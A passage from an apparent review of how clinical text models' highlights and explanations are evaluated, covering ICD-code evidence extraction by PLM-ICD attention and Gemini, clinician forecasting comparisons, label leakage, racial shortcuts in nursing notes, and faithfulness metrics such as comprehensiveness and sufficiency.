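| LLaMA 3.3 | 2.5 | 24.4 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 26.0 | 36 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 11.8 | 4.8 | 56.4 | 8.8 | 16 |

Gemini 2 Flash's F1 score is more than four times PLM-ICD's. Their recall is much closer, at 61.9% of the marked tokens for Gemini and 56.4% for PLM-ICD, but PLM-ICD's highlights were several times longer. Long highlights also lowered the F1 score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked below the other language models even though it found the most evidence.

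LLaMA 3.3 came close to Gemini 2 Flash, and a compressed version that needs about 40 gigabytes of graphics memory scored 34.1. A hospital can run that version on its own machines without sending notes to another company. All of these models are old by late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best language models can now do.

Li and colleagues also tried highlighting every phrase that an existing dataset linked to a medical concept matching the code. This scored only 6.1, partly because the concepts and the hospital's codes did not match. In one note, the dataset linked "fall" to the code for repeated falls, but the hospital had used a code for slipping or tripping on the same level, so "fall" counted as evidence for the wrong code.

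### Why attention scores 37 in one study and 9 in the other

Plain attention from a PLM-ICD model scored 36.6 in Edin and colleagues' test and 8.8 in Li and colleagues'. The second score is the more lenient one because it ignores position, and it falls to 4.3 when positions must match exactly.

Most of the difference comes from the length of the highlights. Edin and colleagues tuned the cut-off for F1, which produced highlights about as long as the marked evidence. Li and colleagues took a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. They report this number as 200 in their main results, but their detailed results list 8.8 for the top 10% of tokens and 8.5 for exactly 200.

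The 200 tokens apply to each code separately. At that setting, PLM-ICD's highlights contained 182,545 tokens in 64 notes, or about 2,850 per note. The average note in the dataset has only about 1,700 tokens, so the highlights for different codes must have overlapped. The marked evidence came to 12,517 tokens. The ceiling on F1 is therefore

2 × 12,517 / (12,517 + 182,545) = 0.128

When matches had to be in the exact position, a perfect method would have scored 12.8, and PLM-ICD scored 4.1. Ignoring position raises the maximum score to 15.0 and PLM-ICD's score to 8.5. Either way, no highlight of this length could have come near Gemini's score.

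The same rule would have sharply lowered the scores in the earlier study by Edin and colleagues. Its top-five figures imply about 3.6 marked tokens per code. If the study had highlighted 200 tokens for each code, even a perfect method would have scored no more than 3.5.

The exact scores are also lower than they should be, most likely because the positions of the highlighted and marked tokens did not line up properly. Highlighting 90% of a note should recover about 90% of the marked tokens, however badly the method ranks them. PLM-ICD's highlights recovered only 33.6% at that setting, but 80.2% when position was ignored, so the position-independent scores are safer to use. The two studies also used different notes, code versions and definitions of evidence, and Li and colleagues trained each model from one random starting point instead of ten. Any of these differences could change the score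 by several points.

### How much of the gap remains at 50 tokens

Li and colleagues also report results for highlights of 50 tokens per code, for the 50 most common codes only. On the measure that ignores position, PLM-ICD scored 12.0 and Gemini 2 Flash 31.4. With these shorter highlights, the gap narrows from 28.5 points to 19.4, though the codes and notes differ slightly between the two comparisons.

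Even a 50-token highlight is almost six times as long as the marked evidence in this test, so it could score at most about 29 if it included all the evidence. Gemini scored higher, with quotations only twice as long as the evidence.

A generous assumption puts a limit on how well attention could have done. PLM-ICD's 50 tokens contained 41.6% of the marked evidence. Suppose that all of it was among the very highest-scoring tokens, so that cutting the highlight to Gemini's length would lose none of it. F1 would then be

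2 × 0.416 / (1 + 1.96) = 0.28

where 1.96 is the length of Gemini's highlights relative to the evidence. Gemini would still lead by about three points. Its advantage is therefore real, but it lies somewhere between three points and 19, and the published results do not narrow it further. A fair test would tune a cut-off for PLM-ICD on some of the marked notes, as Edin and colleagues did, and would try AttInGrad as well as attention. Li and colleagues tested only attention.

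### Quotations that are not in the note

A language model can return a passage that doesn't appear in the note, which an attribution method cannot do. Li and colleagues repeated the instruction to keep the wording unchanged three times in the prompt, and Gemini still altered some passages. They wrote software to find the closest match for each one. It compares the set of words in the quotation, G, with the set in a candidate passage, C:

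score = |G ∩ C| / |G| + |G ∩ C| / |C|

An exact match scores 2. If Gemini returns "diagnosis type 2 diabetes" and the candidate is "diagnosis diabetes", they share two words, so the score is 2/4 + 2/2 = 1.5. The researchers kept only matches above 1.7.

Gemini 2 Flash was later used to select evidence for all 122,004 notes in the collection, producing about 6.2 million passages. Around 93% matched the note exactly or almost exactly, and 2.8% had almost no matching text in it. Some of that 2.8% may be paraphrases, but a coder could not check any of them by searching the note for the same words.

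The score depends heavily on the matching step. When Li and colleagues accepted every match, however poor, F1 fell from about 41 to 21. Candidates only had to begin and end with the same characters as the quotation, so a poor match could cover a long stretch of the note. The highlights more than tripled in length.

That experiment used a new set of quotations for the same 64 notes, and Gemini's F1 was nearly four points higher than in the main comparison. Language models' results therefore vary between runs, as attention highlights do, even with settings that keep randomness low.

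The scoring can count good evidence as an error when the annotator missed it. In one abscess case, Gemini quoted "right scrotal fluctuance", a sign of fluid under the skin, as evidence for a code for inflammation of the scrotum. The annotator had missed this phrase, so it counted as an error. Gemini also quoted "Perineal abscess", which counted as an error too because it is in the wrong part of the body for the code.

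Gemini received only codes that the hospital had assigned, but a real coding system also produces wrong ones. A model asked for passages "related to the code" may return some even when the patient does not have the condition. Li and colleagues' scores do not measure how often Gemini would produce a persuasive quotation for a wrong code.

### Five examples change what the model highlights

For each of the five most common codes, Li and colleagues added the annotator's markings from five notes to the prompt and tested Gemini on the remaining notes.

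| Code | Test notes | F1 without examples | F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 55 | 32.2 | 66.4 |
| High blood lipids | 50 | 59.7 | 78.2 |
| Long-term anticoagulant use | 17 | 43.3 | 54.8 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 11 | 34.8 | 56.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 17 | 37.4 | 44.8 |

The average gain is 18.6 points, far more than any training technique achieved for PLM-ICD, and it required only 25 sets of markings. The last three rows are each based on fewer than 20 notes, so their figures are uncertain.

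The examples led Gemini to quote less for most codes. For high blood pressure, the share of highlighted words that were marked (precision) rose from a fifth to half, while the share of marked words that Gemini found (recall) went from about 93% to 94%. For atrial fibrillation, precision rose from 21% to 41% and recall fell slightly.

For anticoagulants, by contrast, Gemini highlighted more text when given the examples, and recall rose from 51% to 70%. The examples listed aspirin and Plavix alongside warfarin, so Gemini learned to mark antiplatelet drugs for an anticoagulant code. One example for atrial fibrillation was "Troponinemia", a raised level of a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, which is not evidence of an irregular heart rhythm. The gain in F1 does not prove that the quotations became better evidence, because matching an annotator more closely includes copying the annotator's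 mistakes. A hospital could still benefit from this imitation by supplying examples from its own experienced coders.

### Training on marked passages

Marked passages can also serve as training data, with mixed results so far. In Edin and colleagues' experiment, training on 181 notes marked by coders improved attention by 5.6 points but left coding accuracy unchanged. A 2025 study of pathology reports with 99,125 human rationales found that adding reports improved accuracy more than adding rationales did. If the aim is a more accurate model, an annotator's time may be better spent labelling more documents.

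Li and colleagues used Gemini instead of the annotators to quote evidence from about 83,000 notes, then trained PLM-ICD's attention on the quotations. With 50 highlighted tokens per code, F1 rose from 12.2 to 13.2, and coding accuracy hardly changed. At 200 tokens the improvement disappeared. F1 understates the effect because the highest possible F1 is low, and recall at 50 tokens rose from 43.8% to 47.4%, but this is still a small improvement for so many notes.

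Their second approach did not use attention. They trained a tagger on Gemini's quotations from 5,000 notes. The tagger labels each token with the code it supports or with no code. It assigns a code by finding a passage for it, so every code comes with a highlight. The next table compares the tagger with Gemini and with a PLM-ICD model on the 50 most common codes. Span F1 counts only complete passages, and both F1 columns ignore position.

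| System | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 23.7 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 23.0 |
| Tagger | 37.1 | 21.2 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| PLM-ICD, 50 tokens | 7.0 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 4.3 |

The tagger reproduced complete passages better than Gemini, whose quotations it was trained on. Li and colleagues explain that Gemini's quotations are inconsistent from note to note, while a tagger trained on thousands of them learns the common pattern and applies it consistently. Gemini still did better on tokens, because the tagger highlighted little and missed almost four fifths of the marked words. The tagger probably favours short, standard phrases such as disease names, which are easy to match in full. It did best on high blood pressure, where a tagger trained on quotations Gemini produced when given examples reached a token F1 of 86.2.

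The tagger was worse at coding than PLM-ICD. Its F1 was 53.5 against 61.1 when every code had equal weight, and 67.8 against 68.2 when every assignment did. It found more of the correct codes (76% against 69%) but also assigned more wrong ones. A PLM-ICD model trained on the full collection reached 73.4. The tagger did not improve when its training set grew from 3,000 notes to 5,000, so more quotations alone may not close the gap with that model.

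A hospital could avoid the trade-off by using PLM-ICD to assign the codes and a tagger or language model to find the supporting passages. A coder would then get the more accurate codes and the more readable highlights. But the highlights would come from a system that did not choose the codes, so they could not reveal a shortcut like the warfarin model's.

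## Predicting readmission, sepsis and death, where no passage is the right answer

A coder can check code 427.31 against the words "atrial fibrillation" in a note, but no passage in it settles whether the patient will be readmitted. A clinician who judges which words matter is also making a prediction, so a highlight she rejects may be wrong or may mark something she overlooked.

### How well clinicians forecast

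Researchers usually score forecasts by the AUROC, which is how often a patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk estimate than one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, staff estimated the readmission risk of 359 patients leaving a general medicine service. Senior doctors scored 0.689, residents 0.641 and nurses 0.628. The LACE index, a simple formula based on the hospital stay, other illnesses and recent emergency visits, scored 0.620. ClinicalBERT scored 0.71 on MIMIC-III, which is close to the senior doctors' score, though the patients were different.

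Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, compared six physicians with a model on the same patients. The physicians read 20 discharge summaries from a New York hospital system and predicted which patients would be readmitted. A BERT-style model trained on that system's notes identified nine of the 11 readmissions, while the median physician identified half, with the same rate of false alarms. A difference of three or four patients is weak evidence that the model predicts better, but it is a good reason not to treat physicians' opinions as the correct answers.

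Results for death are more mixed. In *The simple observational critical care studies*, students, nurses and physicians had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.68 when they predicted death within six months, and 0.72 when the researchers combined their estimates. *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that physicians predicted 28-day survival or death correctly 90.1% of the time, and nurses 64.4%. These percentages aren't comparable with an AUROC, because someone who predicts survival for everyone will usually be right if few patients die.

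*From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) cites a study of 303 intensive care patients in which physicians scored 0.76 for predicting six-month mortality, and 0.90 when they felt confident. Adding physicians' and nurses' predictions improved a model based on objective measurements, so clinicians evidently notice things that the measurements leave out. When a highlight and a clinician's judgement disagree, either may reflect information that the other lacks.

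Clinicians who agree about a patient may also point to different words. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians to read 300 progress notes from MIMIC-III, judge whether each writer thought the patient was improving, deteriorating or neither, and mark the text that influenced them. Judging what the writer believed should be easier than forecasting, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.19, and all five clinicians agreed on just 32 notes. Even in those notes, the marked passages shared little wording, with an average ROUGE-F1 of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Expert-marked evidence for such judgements would therefore depend heavily on which expert marked it.

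Risk often comes from many weak signs, which is one reason no single passage is the right answer. About 6.5% of the admissions in Huang and colleagues' data led to a readmission, which is odds of 0.07. Suppose a note contains six independent signs, such as a fall and an anticoagulant, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds rise to 0.07 × 1.5⁶ = 0.80, a probability of 44%. Removing any one sign would lower the probability to 35%, and keeping only two would lower it to 14%. Highlighting two of the signs would make medical sense but leave out most of the reason for the prediction, and two clinicians could reasonably choose different pairs.

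### Ranking single words for readmission

In *Language Model Classifier Aligns Better with Physician Word Sensitivity than XGBoost*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared models with clinicians on single words instead of marked passages. They fine-tuned Bio_ClinicalBERT to predict readmission from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Their other model, XGBoost, adds up the results of many small decision trees. It received only word counts, weighted to give rare words more influence, so it had no information about word order.

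Their sensitivity score measures how much a model's output changes when another word replaces word u:

s(u) = (1 / lm) Σ_x Σ_h |f(x) − f(x with h in place of u)|

Here f is the predicted probability of readmission, l is the number of notes x that contain u, and m is the number of replacement words h. Cao and colleagues used 15 replacements for each word. Five were random, five were very common words, and five were words to which Bio_ClinicalBERT, before fine-tuning, assigned a high probability in that position. They replaced only the first occurrence in each note, because replacing every occurrence gave frequent words higher scores.

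With invented probabilities for two notes that contain "fall", and three replacements instead of 15, the calculation looks like this:

| | Original | First replacement | Second replacement | Third replacement | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Note B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The sensitivity score for "fall" is the average of 0.04 and 0.02, which is 0.03. The score does not show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted risk. The real scores for "fall" were 0.021 for Bio_ClinicalBERT and 0.003 for XGBoost.

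The two models' outputs cover different ranges, so the researchers compared ranks instead of raw scores. They chose 49 words with professional advice, and three clinicians rated the importance of each for predicting readmission from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the clinicians' rankings and compared the result with each model's ranking, using Spearman's correlation:

r = 1 − 6ΣD² / [n(n² − 1)]

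D is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. The score is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Bio_ClinicalBERT scored 0.58 and XGBoost 0.13, even though XGBoost predicted readmission slightly better (AUROC 0.715 against 0.700). The next table shows some of the ranks, where 1 is the most important word.

| Word | Clinicians | Bio_ClinicalBERT | XGBoost |
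|---|---|---|---|
| dementia | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| tumor | 3 | 19 | 40 |
| fall | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| anticoagulation | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| expired | 16 | 21 | 1 |
| increase | 32 | 48 | 4 |
| mg | 40 | 42 | 11 |

Both models were sensitive to "fall", as the clinicians would have wanted, but not very sensitive to "anticoagulation". XGBoost ranked "increase" and "mg" highly, apparently because of chance patterns in the training data.

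Bio_ClinicalBERT's agreement with the clinicians came mostly from the words they ranked highest and lowest. The clinicians' top 12 words had an average rank of 11 in the model, and their bottom ten had an average of 36. For the 27 words in between, the model's ranks barely followed the clinicians', averaging 25 for the upper 13 and 29 for the lower 14. The model separated "dementia" from "tablet", but its ranking reflected little of the clinicians' finer judgements.

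### Does agreement with clinicians make a model more robust?

Cao and colleagues argue that a model sensitive to the same things as clinicians is less likely to rely on accidental patterns and should therefore generalise better to other hospitals. They tested both models, without retraining, on 45,120 examples from NYU Langone Health in New York. Bio_ClinicalBERT's AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.633 and XGBoost's from 0.715 to 0.605, so Bio_ClinicalBERT, which agreed better with clinicians, now had the higher AUROC.

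The result fits the argument, but a comparison of two models can't establish it. Bio_ClinicalBERT's pretraining on biomedical text could help it handle unfamiliar phrasing regardless of how it ranks words. XGBoost depended on word frequencies at one Boston hospital. The New York data also covered all clinical departments, not just intensive care. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would need many models of the same type that differ in how closely they match clinicians' judgement.

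The rank correlations are uncertain too. If the 49 words were a random sample, the plausible range would be about 0.35 to 0.74 for Bio_ClinicalBERT and −0.16 to 0.39 for XGBoost. But the researchers picked the words by hand, and another list could have produced a different gap between the two models. They also don't report how closely the three clinicians agreed.

Most importantly, the clinicians rated words ranked across thousands of notes, rather than words highlighted in one patient's note. They saw "fall" without a sentence around it, so they could not tell a fall at home from a fall in blood pressure. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about "alcohol", which can mean drinking or disinfectant. A model could rank words very well overall and still highlight the wrong "fall" for a particular patient.

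### Sentences offered as reasons for sepsis and death

Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, asked a physician to judge explanations for individual patients. They built models on Bio_ClinicalBERT to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and death in intensive care. Bio_ClinicalBERT converted each sentence into numbers, further layers combined the sentences, and an attention layer gave each sentence a weight in the final prediction. Each explanation consisted of the highest-weighted sentences, up to 20 per patient and no more than about a tenth of the text. The AUROC was 0.78 for death and 0.75 for sepsis.

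In the first task, the physician read the selected sentences for a patient one at a time. After each sentence the physician could predict survival or death, or ask for another.

| | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119 | 136 |
| Correct, when the physician reached a decision | 69.2% | 96.3% |
| Sentences read before a correct decision | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Sentences read before a wrong decision | 4.2 | 8.2 |

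Overall, 82.7% of the physician's decisions were correct after reading about four sentences, or roughly 0.5% of the record. Feng and colleagues call this strong evidence that the model extracts the most relevant information. However, they used only patients whose outcome the model had predicted correctly. The figure shows how often the sentences led the physician to the model's answer, but it doesn't show whether they would also have made a wrong prediction convincing. A comparison with randomly chosen sentences would have shown how much the attention weights contributed.

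The physician missed three in ten of the deaths. One reason the physician gave was that an apparently poor condition can lead to opposite outcomes depending on the patient's other illnesses. Four sentences may omit those illnesses. Feng and colleagues suggest showing the whole document with the important parts highlighted, which would restore some of that context.

In the second task, the physician saw the model's prediction and rated the sentences behind it. For mortality, the physician rated 61.7% of the sentences as helpful when the model predicted death and 82.7% when it predicted survival. Among the first four sentences for each patient, 80% were rated helpful, so the weaker overall result came mostly from the lower-weighted sentences.

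The sepsis ratings look better, with valid explanations in 86% of cases, but they depend on unusual definitions. An explanation for a positive prediction was valid if it contained any helpful sentence. Positive cases had about 16 sentences each, so this standard was easy to meet, and 96.4% of them met it even though only 41.8% of the sentences were helpful. For negative predictions, a sentence with no bearing on sepsis counted as helpful. The rules are explicit, and the researchers worked them out with the physician to avoid arbitrary judgements, but they make the 86% a poor measure of how much a clinician would learn from the highlights.

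### Rationales chosen before the prediction

Taylor, Sha and colleagues (2021), in *Rationale production to support clinical decision-making*, tested InfoCal, in which a selector picks words from the discharge summary and a predictor receives only those words. During training, another module works from the full text, and a discriminator learns to distinguish that module's features from the selector's. The selector learns to make the two sets of features indistinguishable, which pushes it to keep the information that matters for the prediction and drop the rest.

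InfoCal predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.689. Logistic regression on word counts from the full input scored 0.702, so discarding most of the words reduced performance only slightly. Bio_ClinicalBERT scored 0.723 and Huang and colleagues' ClinicalBERT scored 0.805. Huang and colleagues reported 0.714 for their model on a cohort with the same number of readmissions. Taylor and colleagues do not explain the difference, which makes ClinicalBERT's large lead hard to trust.

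The comparison of explanations is much smaller, using only one passage about a patient with heart failure. The passage is highlighted using ClinicalBERT's attention, a method that traces the output backwards through ClinicalBERT's layers, and InfoCal's selected words. The three sets of highlights overlapped only partly, although all accompanied a prediction of readmission. No clinician rated them. In the passage, a doctor prescribes warfarin for high blood pressure, which warfarin does not treat, so a clinician might well have objected to the text before considering any highlight.

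Taylor and colleagues found that InfoCal's rationales lacked fluency and often made no sense on their own. They had removed the component of the original InfoCal that rewarded fluent selections because it made the predictions worse. They concluded that a proper evaluation will probably need evidence marked by clinicians. Nagoor and colleagues' later results suggest that clinicians would mark this evidence much less consistently for readmission than for diagnosis codes.

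Comparisons with clinicians are still small. In *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, a physician with more than 30 years' experience reviewed risk curves and explanations for 20 transplant patients and found many of the rises in predicted risk plausible. The cases included false alarms and missed deaths, which Feng and colleagues' evaluation did not include. But the explanations pointed to laboratory results, which have clearer medical meanings than words in a note.

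### When the note gives away the outcome

A highlight can look excellent because the note already contains the answer. This label leakage is a particular danger with hospital records because staff keep writing notes after they have recognised a problem. For example, a model that predicts sepsis from the words "septic shock" is only repeating a diagnosis already in the note.

To guard against this, Feng and colleagues excluded discharge summaries and any notes written after the outcome. For the sepsis task, they also deleted every sentence containing "sepsis" or "septic" and kept only nursing and physician notes, because the mix of note types differed between patients with and without sepsis. Earlier work on sepsis had removed only the discharge summaries, which leaves the diagnosis in any progress note that mentions it.

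Deleting the word "septic" from a note does not remove other signs that the doctor suspected sepsis. If a note reads "Fever overnight. Blood cultures sent, started vancomycin. Likely septic," the first two sentences alone show that the doctor suspected a serious infection and was treating it. Feng and colleagues included notes from up to 24 hours after the first signs of widespread inflammation, and acknowledge that staff may enter a description of infection after giving antibiotics. A highlight on the fever and the cultures would satisfy a physician, but the model might have detected the treating doctor's conclusion instead of predicting it.

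Martin-Loeches and Cai consider language about comfort care, limits on treatment and family meetings the main source of leakage in predictions of death. Staff write such sentences once they expect the patient to die. A physician rating highlights would probably find "family meeting held, comfort measures only" very helpful, so this leakage can raise both physicians' ratings and the model's accuracy. Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay, and again without the last 48. They note that this also removes real warning signs, which tend to appear in the same period.

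Whether a phrase is a leak depends on when the model has to make its prediction. Mu and Chen's model predicts death after discharge, so it can legitimately use a decision to give palliative care, but the same information would be a leak in a model meant to warn doctors on the first day of a stay. Discharge summaries raise the same issue for readmission, because doctors may write them after the patient has left. When Huang and colleagues used only notes from the first two or three days, ClinicalBERT's AUROC fell from 0.714 to about 0.67.

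### Leaks that highlights can expose

Some leaks are obvious from a model's most important features. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately built models with a leak, predicting death in hospital from the diagnosis codes of the same MIMIC-IV admission, which coders finalise only after discharge. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and its strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

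The mistake is common in published work. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs. These inputs were codes rather than notes, but readers can check highlighted text in the same way, by asking when it entered the record as well as whether it makes medical sense.

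Cao and colleagues' word ranking may contain a similar leak. XGBoost was more sensitive to "expired" than to any of the other 48 words, and in hospital notes "expired" usually means the patient died. Patients who die in hospital cannot be readmitted, so Huang and colleagues removed them from their data. Cao and colleagues don't mention doing this, and their labelling rule labels any admission with no later one as negative. If these patients remained in the data, "expired" would be an almost perfect sign of a negative label, which could explain some of XGBoost's small lead in Boston.

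Bio_ClinicalBERT may have used the same leak. It ranked "expired" only 21st when the researchers replaced the word's first occurrence, but the word had the fourth-highest score of the 13 they tested when they replaced every occurrence. A summary of a fatal stay can state the death more than once, so changing one mention may leave the answer in the text. The clinicians ranked "expired" 16th, so Bio_ClinicalBERT's 21st place counts as good agreement in the rank correlation.

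Other features are harder to interpret. Superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in Ramadan and colleagues' XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable. But corneal injuries also occur when sedated patients' eyes do not close fully, which would point to a sicker patient. The importance score does not show whether the code raised or lowered the model's prediction, so it is consistent with both explanations.

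### Shortcuts that look like ordinary medicine

A shortcut made of ordinary clinical words is much harder to notice than the odd-looking "Your" and underscores in Miok and colleagues' length-of-stay demonstration. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for traces of race in nursing notes from MIMIC-III and from a New York hospital. They removed explicit terms such as "Black" and "Caucasian", then trained models to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black or White. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 on the New York notes.

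Some of the clues were illnesses that are more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease. Others reflected what nurses had noticed or chosen to write. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, so staff may have been missing skin problems on darker skin. "Husband" also predicted that a patient was White, and it appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. In one test, the model changed its prediction to White when the researchers took a sentence describing a loving and caring family from another note and added it to text about a Black patient.

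Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the MIMIC-III notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and said they were guessing in about three quarters of their answers. This is weaker evidence of a gap between people and models than it appears, because the model would not have done well on these ten notes either. The researchers chose four that it had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The best model had also used all of each patient's notes. The survey still shows that physicians can read a note without noticing information about race that a model might extract from the full record.

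To test how a model might use this information, the researchers simulated a biased treatment decision. They took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half the patients an invented condition that called for treatment. In the simulation, Black patients with the condition received the treatment less often. A model trained on these decisions, with no explicit mention of race, learned part of the bias. When the gap in treatment was 30 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10 points.

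The experiment shows why highlights could fail to reveal that a model uses race, though it does not show that any readmission or mortality model uses race in this way. Paleness can be a sign of blood loss, and a husband at home may make readmission less likely, so a clinician would have good medical reasons to accept either word. Adam and colleagues conclude that experts could not recognise the racial information in highlighted words even if the highlighting method worked perfectly. A short list of words would also miss much of that information, since the model still identified race with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each group. They found the bias in their simulation by comparing the model's recommendations for Black and White patients, which requires no highlights.

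## Testing whether the highlights reflect what the model used

Ratings and marked evidence show how well a highlight agrees with people's judgement. To test whether it also reflects what the model used, researchers edit the note, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the highlight implies.

### Two scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the two scores that have become standard. If m(x) is the model's output for the full text and r stands for the highlighted words, then

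comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the hypothetical warfarin model, which assigns code 427.31 because of "warfarin" and "fall", gives the full note a score of 0.90, the note without those two words 0.35, and the two words alone 0.80. A highlight on the two words then has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so the highlight does well on both measures, though a coder would reject it.

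The coder would prefer a highlight on "atrial fibrillation". Removing those words leaves an output of 0.88, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02. This figure alone doesn't prove that the model didn't use the diagnosis, because the output would also barely change if the model could use either the diagnosis or the drug, which is still in the note. Sufficiency can distinguish the two cases. Given only "atrial fibrillation", a model that can use either would still output about 0.90, for a sufficiency near zero. A model that relies on warfarin might output 0.20, for a sufficiency of 0.70.

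A highlight that covered the whole note would get excellent scores, so researchers have to fix the length in advance. DeYoung and colleagues either highlight the average number of words that people marked or average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They also score random highlights for comparison.

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, none of them made up of hospital notes. The next table gives the results for movie reviews, which a BERT-based model classified as positive or negative. The first column would be 1 if every word people marked ranked above every unmarked word.

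| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders on agreement with people and on comprehensiveness. Attention agreed best with people in five of the collection's seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness in all seven. In a dataset of articles about clinical trials, attention scored 0.506 for agreement and the other two methods about 0.015, yet removing attention's top words changed the output no more than removing random words. The model performed poorly on that dataset, so this result alone is weak evidence. LIME also has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it finds its words by removing words.

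### Text with holes in it

Deleting the highlighted words leaves text unlike the notes the model was trained on. If the predicted probability then falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the words may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to the unfamiliar text. This problem affects sufficiency more than comprehensiveness, because sufficiency keeps only the highlighted words and can reduce a 1,700-token discharge summary to a handful of tokens. LIME has the same weakness because it also deletes words from the note.

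The easiest check is to remove the same number of random words. If the output barely changes, the gaps alone do not explain the effect of removing the highlighted words. But most random words matter little to a note's meaning, and removing "the" disturbs a sentence less than removing a diagnosis.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier researchers' recommendation to replace words with the mask token instead of deleting them. The token is common in BERT's pretraining data, and masking keeps the remaining words in their positions. But fine-tuning normally involves no masks, so a masked note still differs from the notes used to train the part of the model that assigns the codes.

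A more thorough remedy is to remove the highlighted words from all the training notes, train a new model and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. The new model has been trained on notes with these gaps, but it is a different model. If "warfarin" and "fall" were removed everywhere, it could learn to assign code 427.31 from "atrial fibrillation" and be just as accurate. The test would then wrongly suggest that the original model had not relied on "warfarin". DeYoung and colleagues tested the existing model instead, so their results at least apply to the model being explained.

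### Scores from different models are not comparable

Edin and colleagues show the next problem with two tiny models that each add up the weights of four words. The models are so simple that the correct explanation is known exactly, and both highlights are perfectly faithful.

| Weights of the four words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

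Comprehensiveness is the average drop in a model's output as words are removed from most to least important. For the first model, the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7 at the first step, and it scores 0.90. Sufficiency is measured here by removing the least important words first. The second model gets better scores only because it relies on fewer words. The highest possible comprehensiveness also depended on how a model combined words. It was 0.60 with "or" rules and 0.925 with "and" rules.

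Real models differ as much. On one dataset, the highest score any ordering of the words could achieve averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and rather poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models. A readmission model that adds up many weak signs would probably score worse than a coding model that relies on disease names, even if their highlights were equally faithful.

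Their remedy rescales each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both tiny models then get a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the two limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries every order in which the words could be removed, and 12 words have 479 million possible orders. A faster search keeps only the few most promising orders at each step, but keeping five would still require about 14 million runs of the model for a 1,700-token discharge summary. The correction is unnecessary when comparing two highlighting methods on the same note and model, because the limits are the same for both methods.

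### The dispute over attention

Coding researchers relied heavily on highlights based on attention weights, but Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that these weights largely fail as explanations. They added an attention layer to a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions. Two of their tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. In one, the model decided whether a patient had the code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic.

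Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For patients with diabetes, τ was 0.38 in both comparisons, so attention agreed with each of the other measures on the order of about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients was 0.68. Jain and Wallace suspect that each position in the LSTM already contains information from other words by the time attention weighs it. Edin and colleagues later suspected that the punctuation in PLM-ICD also contains information from other words.

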